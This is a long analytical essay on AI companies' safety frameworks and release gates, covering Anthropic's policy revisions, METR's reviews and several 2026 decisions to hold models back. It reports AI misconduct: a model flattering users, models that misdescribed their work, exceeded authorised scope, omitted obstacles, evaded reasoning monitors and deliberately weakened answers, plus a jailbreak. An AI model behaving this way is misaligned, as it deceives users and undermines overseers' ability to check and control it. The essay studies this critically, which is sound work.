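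Anthropic retained some commitments to delay, but they now depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

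These conditions reverse the usual burden of proof. Under the ambulance service's gate, an unclear result counts as a failure and delays the software's release. Under version 3, Anthropic has to wait only if the evidence about its rivals is clear. Companies hide their unreleased models from one another, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. Its promise about being ahead also lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead. A company that is three months ahead loses that lead if it stops for three months, so a delay could end the promise that required it.

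Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause when the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 required fully unredacted Risk Reports to be available to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance.

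Version 3.4 also narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. Suppose AI tools make research twice as fast as it would be without them, but progress is getting harder for other reasons, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wanted to catch progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. The change fits that stated purpose, but a company in this position would depend heavily on AI researchers whose work it might not be able to check, and it would still not have crossed the threshold.

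### The argument from competition

Anthropic justifies version 3 as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the public faces the combined risk from all AI developers, so one company pausing while others carry on may not make anyone safer. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models.

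A calculation with invented numbers shows when this is right. Suppose a careful developer has 40% of the world's AI users and a careless one has 60%. Each percentage point of users adds 1 unit of risk at the careful company and 3 at the careless one, so the total is 40 + 180 = 220. If the careful company shuts down and all its users switch to the rival, the total rises to 300. If only a fifth of them switch and the rest stop using AI, it falls to 204. The break-even point is a third, because the careful company adds a third as much risk per user as its rival. If the rival were riskier, fewer users would have to switch before the pause did harm.

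The calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but a leading company's releases also push others to hurry. If a pause led the careless rival to slow down, or persuaded a government to act, it could reduce the total even if most users switched. This is partly why Williams and Freund of GovAI warned that admitting high risk in a report would be a weaker signal than pausing.

The argument also fits some dangers better than others. A terrorist who can't use one company's model may use another's, so withholding the first model might achieve little. But if a company's own AI systems sabotage its research, the risk comes from that company's decision to rely on them, and it doesn't automatically move elsewhere when the company stops. The case for continuing then depends on the claim that a careful company has to stay at the frontier to be useful, and every developer can say that about itself.

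Anthropic admits that the situation it wanted to prepare for, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". The broader exception in version 2 already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a reckless rival appeared, but version 3 lets it depart from the stricter standards without identifying one. Anthropic also blamed politics, and City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes its complaint that policymakers had come to favour competitiveness and growth, while discussion of safety had made little headway in Washington.

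Mowshowitz thinks the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also objects to the two columns, arguing that if the industry recommendations describe what it would take to keep the risk low, any developer that does less is by its own account not doing enough. He reads the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and since Anthropic can change it at any time, he thinks it all depends on trust in the company.

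According to City AM, Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had said from the beginning that it would have to revise the policy quickly. This is true, and the first version included a procedure for changing the policy. But readers in 2023 would not have known from that procedure that Anthropic might drop the commitment to pause entirely.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a more substantial answer when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the loss of unilateral commitments in a long list of complaints about the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company something, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological content very aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic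 to make several of them.

Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but weaker evidence of what the company will do when a pause would cost far more, which was the situation the old commitment covered. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. A rule that bound every developer would answer most of the argument that competition prevents a company from waiting, but until one exists, each company can cite its competitors as the reason not to.

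### Who signs at Anthropic

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They then inform the board and the trust, but if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, both bodies must explicitly approve the report.

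It makes sense to require a more senior signature here, because the excuse a company under pressure is most likely to use is that its rivals are just as dangerous. However, somebody has to decide whether marginal risk plays a "major role" in the argument, and the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. The American military's scheme for accepting risks has the same weakness.

Changing the policy is easier than getting that approval. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it "in consultation with" the trust but does not need the trust's consent. On paper, the board could therefore amend the policy to remove the trust's right to approve a report, even if the trust objected.

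According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the trust can also appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three seats. But all seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute about whether to hold back a model for more tests. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 made such a dispute more expensive for the founders to lose, because each founder's stake was by then worth over $20 billion.

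### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under its first framework, OpenAI scored models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas of danger. It planned to release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and to stop developing any that still scored critical.

The April 2025 version kept only the upper two levels. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks these capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It stopped tracking persuasion, one of the original four areas.

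OpenAI will not release a model it rates High until it judges that safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. A model it rates Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further work until it has specified what those must be. As written, this is a firmer gate than any that remains in Anthropic's policy.

But the 2025 version also has an exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that a reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which didn't require Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer.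 But they only ensure that OpenAI isn't the least careful developer, and they don't prevent a gradual decline. If every company may lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one, a single careless release can lower standards across the industry.

Google DeepMind built its framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Its tests have an alert threshold meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, Google's staff write a safety case, and the company releases the model widely only if an internal governance body finds the case adequate. The third version, from September 2025, added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that can greatly accelerate AI research,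 which matters because such a model could do damage without reaching a customer.

In February 2025, a year before Anthropic rewrote its policy, Google made a similar argument about competition in its framework. It described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, April 2025 version | Google DeepMind, September 2025 version |
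| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What blocks a release | The responsible officials find the risk unacceptable, a promised protection is missing, or Anthropic is clearly ahead and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained | A High model lacks sufficient safeguards; a Critical model can also halt development | A model has reached a critical capability level and has no adequate safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the trust if marginal risk plays a major role | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | A governance body inside the company |
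| How the rule can change | The board approves a change after consulting the trust | The safety group advises and the leadership decides, as for a release | The company revises the framework itself |

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework, so the middle column describes the rules it had decided to replace.

None of the three companies needs outside permission to release a model under its own framework or to change that framework. All three set their limits in words. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more precise than most, but it still left considerable room for disagreement in 2026.

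### What outside reviewers made of the Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its policy requires the company to explain whether the benefits of its systems justify their risks, and to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as risky. The report also covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally. It is more like a regular inspection than a release gate, because it follows a timetable and covers models already in use on a given date. A new model can therefore come out between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis of the model's risks when releasing it.

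In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the same lines (METR, 2026). METR had therefore helped to change Anthropic's argument as an outside reviewer, although it had no power over the company's models.

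The August report's conclusion depended on measurement. Version 3.4 gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. The second requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

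"Double" has a particular meaning here. It means making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and training methods that are three times as efficient, which together make a 9-fold improvement. Two such years would bring 9 × 9 = 81, so a company at double speed improves its models 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold. In general, if progress is *r* times as fast as normal, the improvement in a year is

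9<sup>*r*</sup>

Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR, which had seen the private version, calculated that the report's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold improvement and a factor of 2 gives an 81-fold one, and no existing measurement of AI progress is nearly accurate enough to tell them apart.

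In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

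On the same day, METR published a broader study of Anthropic, based on interviews with its researchers and internal data that included test scores for unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study's main estimate was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI itself. In Anthropic's example, that range corresponds to an improvement of between 17-fold and more than 700-fold in a year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the study and the policy together and thought the threshold had probably been crossed.

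Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the missing evidence mattered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the acceleration would help other developers speed up, increasing the danger.

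This is a real dilemma, though a convenient one for the company, since the same details are commercially valuable. The reviews still gave the public much more than most other companies' frameworks would have required Anthropic to reveal. Mowshowitz had doubted the reports would be useful, but he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because the August edition disclosed new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic could have withheld.

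### The threshold Anthropic crossed in November 2026

Anthropic used the prospectus for its planned public share sale to declare that it had crossed the threshold. Zinner compared successive drafts. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's reviews, it said it had met the threshold.

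The day before, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that the model did not seem to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and its policy allows it to act on an expectation. Allowing this is reasonable, because an acceleration shows up in test scores only after the research that caused it is finished, so a company that waited for proof would always be late. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

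Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website two days later. Wider attention came on the eve of the share sale, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of that report, doesn't name the part, but it was almost certainly this threshold. The summary also mentions that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI development, accused Anthropic of racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

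Crossing the threshold called for the measures in the last row of Anthropic's table, measures the company had planned since February, but it did not trigger an automatic pause. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* had recorded in October that one of these measures, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, was complete. Under the old policy, such a declaration would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down unless it had far stronger protections.

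It is less clear whether the declaration triggered the policy's other provisions. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic had declared that the company as a whole met the threshold, but doubted that its newest released model did. Read literally, the policy might therefore not require a review until a later model arrives, although METR had just carried one out. The promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead also covers models that it "will imminently develop", so it could apply sooner, but only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

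These events give some support to Karnofsky's view that companies are more honest about danger when honesty doesn't carry an unreasonable penalty. Nine months after removing the pause, Anthropic declared a threshold crossed based on a forecast, though it could have waited for firmer data. But it had other reasons to be candid. METR had just told the public that the threshold might have been crossed in July, and a company selling shares can face serious legal trouble if it hides a known risk from buyers.

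On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the start of training from November by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. None of the company's plans for the threshold requires security to improve before training starts, so the delay was voluntary unless the promise about being ahead applied.

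## Which AI models were held back, and on what criteria

Anthropic's postponed training run was at least the fifth time in 2026 that safety concerns delayed, restricted or stopped work on a leading American AI model. People who favour hard gates can cite these decisions as evidence that written rules restrain AI developers. Sceptics reply that executives usually stopped by choice. Which of them is right depends on what the criterion was, whether it was public before the results came in, who made the decision, and how much the company lost as a result.

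### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

A year earlier, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, despite its testers' doubts. The updated model was noticeably more likely to flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

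Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users who tried it in A/B tests liked it. In an A/B test, a company gives some people the new version and others the old one, then compares how they respond. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that the expert testers had been told to concentrate on tone and style, and that nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy either.

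An A/B test is a poor way to detect flattery, because people tend to enjoy it. The update was likely to score better the more it flattered users. The testers had a concern they couldn't quantify, like Boisjoly on the night before the Challenger launch.

OpenAI broke no published rule by launching the GPT-4o update. Holding it back would have done little harm, since the older version worked well enough for OpenAI to return to it within days. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that the company afterwards said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as "launch blocking", like other safety risks. Testers' doubts could now stop a release, at least in principle. But this general promise doesn't define how much flattery is too much, so somebody at OpenAI still has to judge that for each model.

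### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic finished Mythos, a model it chose not to sell to the public. According to aicentral's *Grounded*, Mythos was a new class of model above the company's previous best, and Anthropic offered it only to organisations that manage critical infrastructure, through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing.

The choice of partners suggests that Anthropic was worried about the model's skill at hacking. If so, its published policy did not require the restriction, because none of the policy's capability thresholds concerned cyberattacks. Anthropic's leaders seem to have relied on their own judgement instead. The restriction delayed general sales of the model by about two months.

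Developers can limit who may use a model instead of releasing it to everyone or withholding it entirely. Anthropic took a similar middle course when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 had the same underlying design as Mythos, but classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

Another restriction made Fable 5 give deliberately weaker answers, without notifying users, when it detected work on developing frontier AI models. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document, and developers found it within hours. The company apologised within two days and promised to make every such switch visible, but it kept the restriction.

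### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 was on sale for three days before Anthropic suspended it. On the afternoon of 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with restricted access. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time and saw no other practical way to comply, so it switched both models off for everyone.

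IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) traces the order to Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor. Amazon's researchers had found a series of prompts that got Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about it.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to act and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. Amodei argued in several calls with officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass, and Sacks may have taken this for a refusal.

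Anthropic also argued from marginal risk. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, known security flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It thought the government's standard was impossible to meet. Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* (2026) quotes its warning that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". No developer has made a model that nobody can jailbreak, so a gate that allowed no jailbreaks would block every release. But the government never said this was its rule. It published no criterion, and its order gave no details of the danger.

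The order also used export controls, an odd tool for the purpose because they restrict who may receive a technology. Americans could still use the same prompts on the same model. A safety rule would have been based on how much harm the model could do in anyone's hands.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic had worked with the department and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of test cases.

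Nobody had announced 99% as a pass mark, and it is hard to say how safe that level is. If one attempt in a hundred gets through and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 69 times has an even chance of succeeding at least once (0.99<sup>69</sup> ≈ 0.5). In practice, similarly worded attempts will tend to fail together, and Anthropic may notice a user who keeps trying. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to vetted American organisations.

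### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "Critical" level for hacking, which calls for safeguards even during development. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, which it was still developing, might have reached that level.

OpenAI paused its internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security requirements had caused "significant costs and delays" to research.

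OpenAI went further than its framework literally required, because it acted while still unsure whether Astra had crossed the threshold. It adopted the same rule for alerts from the systems that monitor its models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever the model was doing. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as the ambulance service's 95% rule does. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

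On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had established that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level. The company released it later that month with stronger safeguards and limited access.

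Of the models developers held back in 2026, Astra provides the best evidence that a release gate can work. OpenAI had published the criterion sixteen months earlier. When the model seemed to meet it, OpenAI stopped work, even though this hurt the company, and released the model only after adding protections.

But the evidence has two weaknesses. OpenAI tightened its controls soon after a serious security incident in July that involved a different model. Although it said the changes were not solely a response to that incident, it would probably have made some of them even without a Critical threshold. OpenAI also decided for itself when the protections were good enough. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company bases such decisions on one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards.

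The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI began to rewrite the framework just as its models reached the thresholds. Anthropic had similarly narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. The timing is suspicious, but in August OpenAI was also applying tougher safeguards than before, so the comparison with Anthropic is not entirely fair.

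### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026, but shelved it in late September. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them first.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on telling users about its work. Jain also said that anything to do with safety involves "a trade-off". A model either meets a bar or doesn't, whereas a trade-off lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. NDTV Profit reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at persisting with hard tasks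 but that this did not make up for its faults, so OpenAI treated honesty and scope more like separate gates than parts of an average.

But OpenAI had published no pass mark for either of them, and its framework tracks only weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement. The decision seems to follow from the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update to let bad behaviour block a launch. Outsiders know that the model failed, but not by how much or what score it needed to pass.

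OpenAI next released GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so holding back GPT-6.1 Astra made users wait between about two and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October it would have arrived. According to OpenAI's safety document, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning, at least in some tests.

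Leaving out an obstacle is a failure of honest reporting, one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may well have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra and only slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may also have accepted in November what it had refused in September. Anyone could check which happened if OpenAI had published its limit and a figure for each model. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the decline, since the question would not have come up otherwise.

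### Safety cases for training

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, the same day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case. For now, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings unpredicted behaviour, which makes it hard to argue as rigorously as engineers do in aviation or nuclear power.

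The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out what the guidelines recommend:

- Developers should stop rewarding models for cheating, by cleaning up the training tasks and penalising attempts to exploit them.
- They should track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- The automated graders that score a model should not see its written reasoning, so that it has no incentive to make that reasoning look good.
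- Developers should use partly trained models to attack their own containment, and repair the gaps they find.
- They should keep tamper-proof records of what models do, and a live monitor should be able to pause a run automatically.

The monitor should catch nearly every real violation, which probably means accepting more false alarms.

The blocking levels for recognising tests would be hard gates in an otherwise advisory scheme. They would address a real problem, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training, not model release.

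*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument about deployment, so a safety case for training has to prove something different. Unlike the finished design an aircraft maker argues about, a model keeps changing while it trains, so last week's tests may no longer describe it. The developer has to argue mainly that its containment and monitoring would cope with whatever the model becomes.

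People outside the company will soon test parts of that argument. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, and it says their work will complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to seek defeaters for claims of this kind. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence.

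### OpenAI's reviews at three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. By 18 November, the company required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI assumes that the model may not be trustworthy. It trains the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments with no live internet connection, and has its strongest models try to break out of them. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that they can then give it access to more of the internet, company messages and code. Containment then protects less, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the systems around it. In external deployment, the model becomes available to people and organisations outside OpenAI.

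The review before internal deployment is useful because a gate only before public release would have let OpenAI's staff use GPT-6.1 Astra freely even after the company found it unfit to release.

OpenAI's arrangement requires a review but is vaguer about who conducts it. The company writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. As a standard, this wording creates no duty. The company may mean that only difficult cases go to the group, but then somebody has to decide which cases are difficult. The test at each stage is whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", so the reviewers decide what is sufficient.

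The reviews also depend on monitoring, which OpenAI acknowledges works only if a model's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing. The day before, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, whose ability to evade some monitors had improved. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage, but he expects this to stop working in the cases that matter most.

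### What six weeks cost Anthropic

Anthropic's delay of its next training run from November to January differs from all these cases because the model did not yet exist, so no test result could have triggered the decision. The company postponed pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns general patterns from data.

The criterion was Anthropic's new set of security and alignment standards. According to Mathur, as part of this work Anthropic built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and began to replace other companies' software with its own.

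Amodei considers six weeks a substantial loss because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, so six weeks is between a tenth and a quarter of that gap. OpenAI would have lost far less by holding back the GPT-4o update.

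A gate would prevent training from starting until Anthropic had met the standard, however long that took. Anthropic has instead named a month, January. Outsiders will find out how binding the standard is only if the work is unfinished when January arrives.

Another measure in the same essay is easier to assess. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. During that time, it may use the model for safety and security work once the model has been cleared for internal use. The company calls this an experiment and could abandon it, but an embedded evaluator could check the dates to see whether Anthropic had kept to it.

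Amodei (2026) also makes a much larger promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not specify what evidence would justify that belief, so the promise depends entirely on Anthropic's own judgement.

### Did gates stop these models, or did leaders?

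| Decision | Criterion | Published beforehand? | Who decided | Cost | How it worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawing the GPT-4o update | Excessive flattery | No | OpenAI | An update lost after three days | Judgement |
| Restricting Claude Mythos Preview | Apparently its skill at hacking | No | Anthropic | About two months of general sales | Judgement |
| Suspending Claude Fable 5 | A way around its safeguards | No | The US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended it to all users | Nearly three weeks offline | A binding order based on officials' judgement |
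| Pausing work on GPT-6 Astra | The Critical level for cyberattacks | Yes, in April 2025 | OpenAI | Two weeks of some training, and longer delays elsewhere | A gate, though OpenAI judged the safeguards |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Honest reporting and staying within scope | No pass mark | OpenAI | An October launch | An internal bar that outsiders cannot check |
| Delaying Anthropic's training run | Higher security and alignment standards | No | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Judgement |

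Only the pause on GPT-6 Astra followed a threshold that the developer had published in advance. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the company's management makes the final decision, so its leaders could have rejected their advisers' recommendation and gone ahead. But they would have had to break a published rule or change it publicly. The threshold probably made it harder for OpenAI to go ahead in August 2026, which is about the most that a company's self-imposed gate can do.

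The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, supports relying on judgement. OpenAI held the model back even though no outsider could have accused it of breaking its framework if it had launched the model and described its faults in the safety document, as it did with the smaller faults of GPT-6.2 Astra. Defenders of judgement can fairly say that people looking at the model's behaviour as a whole caught a danger that no published threshold covered. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is a similar example.

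Leaders who can hold a model back can also choose to release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o when the figures looked good. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". The allegation is unproven, and the shelved launch is some evidence against it. But a company has much more reason to announce that it held a model back than to describe a meeting where someone argued for doing so and lost. The public learned what happened the night before the Challenger launch because a presidential commission could question the people involved, but no comparable inquiry exists for these six decisions.

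Claude Fable 5 is the only model whose developer had no choice about holding it back. Officials made that decision without having published a criterion. A company made the decision with the clearest criterion, and could have overruled it.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios about a debate over permanently keeping some future models in-house or halting the training of more advanced ones. Neither company has announced such a policy, and Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model in-house does not remove the risk.

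In September, after another security incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that it did so without knowing whether its rivals were holding themselves to a similar standard. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company now cites the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for standards that would apply to every developer.

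## Who can enforce a gate on AI developers

A standard for every developer would remove that disadvantage only if each company expected the others to follow it. A regulator could enforce the standard, but some agreements hold without one. Whether an agreement holds without a regulator depends on how much a developer gains by breaking it and whether its rivals would notice.

### When a shared gate holds

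Suppose developers A and B agree not to release their next models until they have stronger safeguards. Each can wait, as agreed, or release early. The table shows invented profits in billions of dollars, with A's profit first:

| | B waits | B releases early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases early | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A earns $4 billion by releasing early and $3 billion by waiting. If B releases early, A earns $1 billion by also releasing early and nothing by waiting. Whatever B does, A earns $1 billion more by releasing early, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both release early and earn $1 billion each, although they would have earned $3 billion each if both had waited.

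Now suppose a regulator fines early releasers an amount *F* (in billions), and catches them with probability *p*. Waiting becomes the better choice for both when

*p* × *F* > 1

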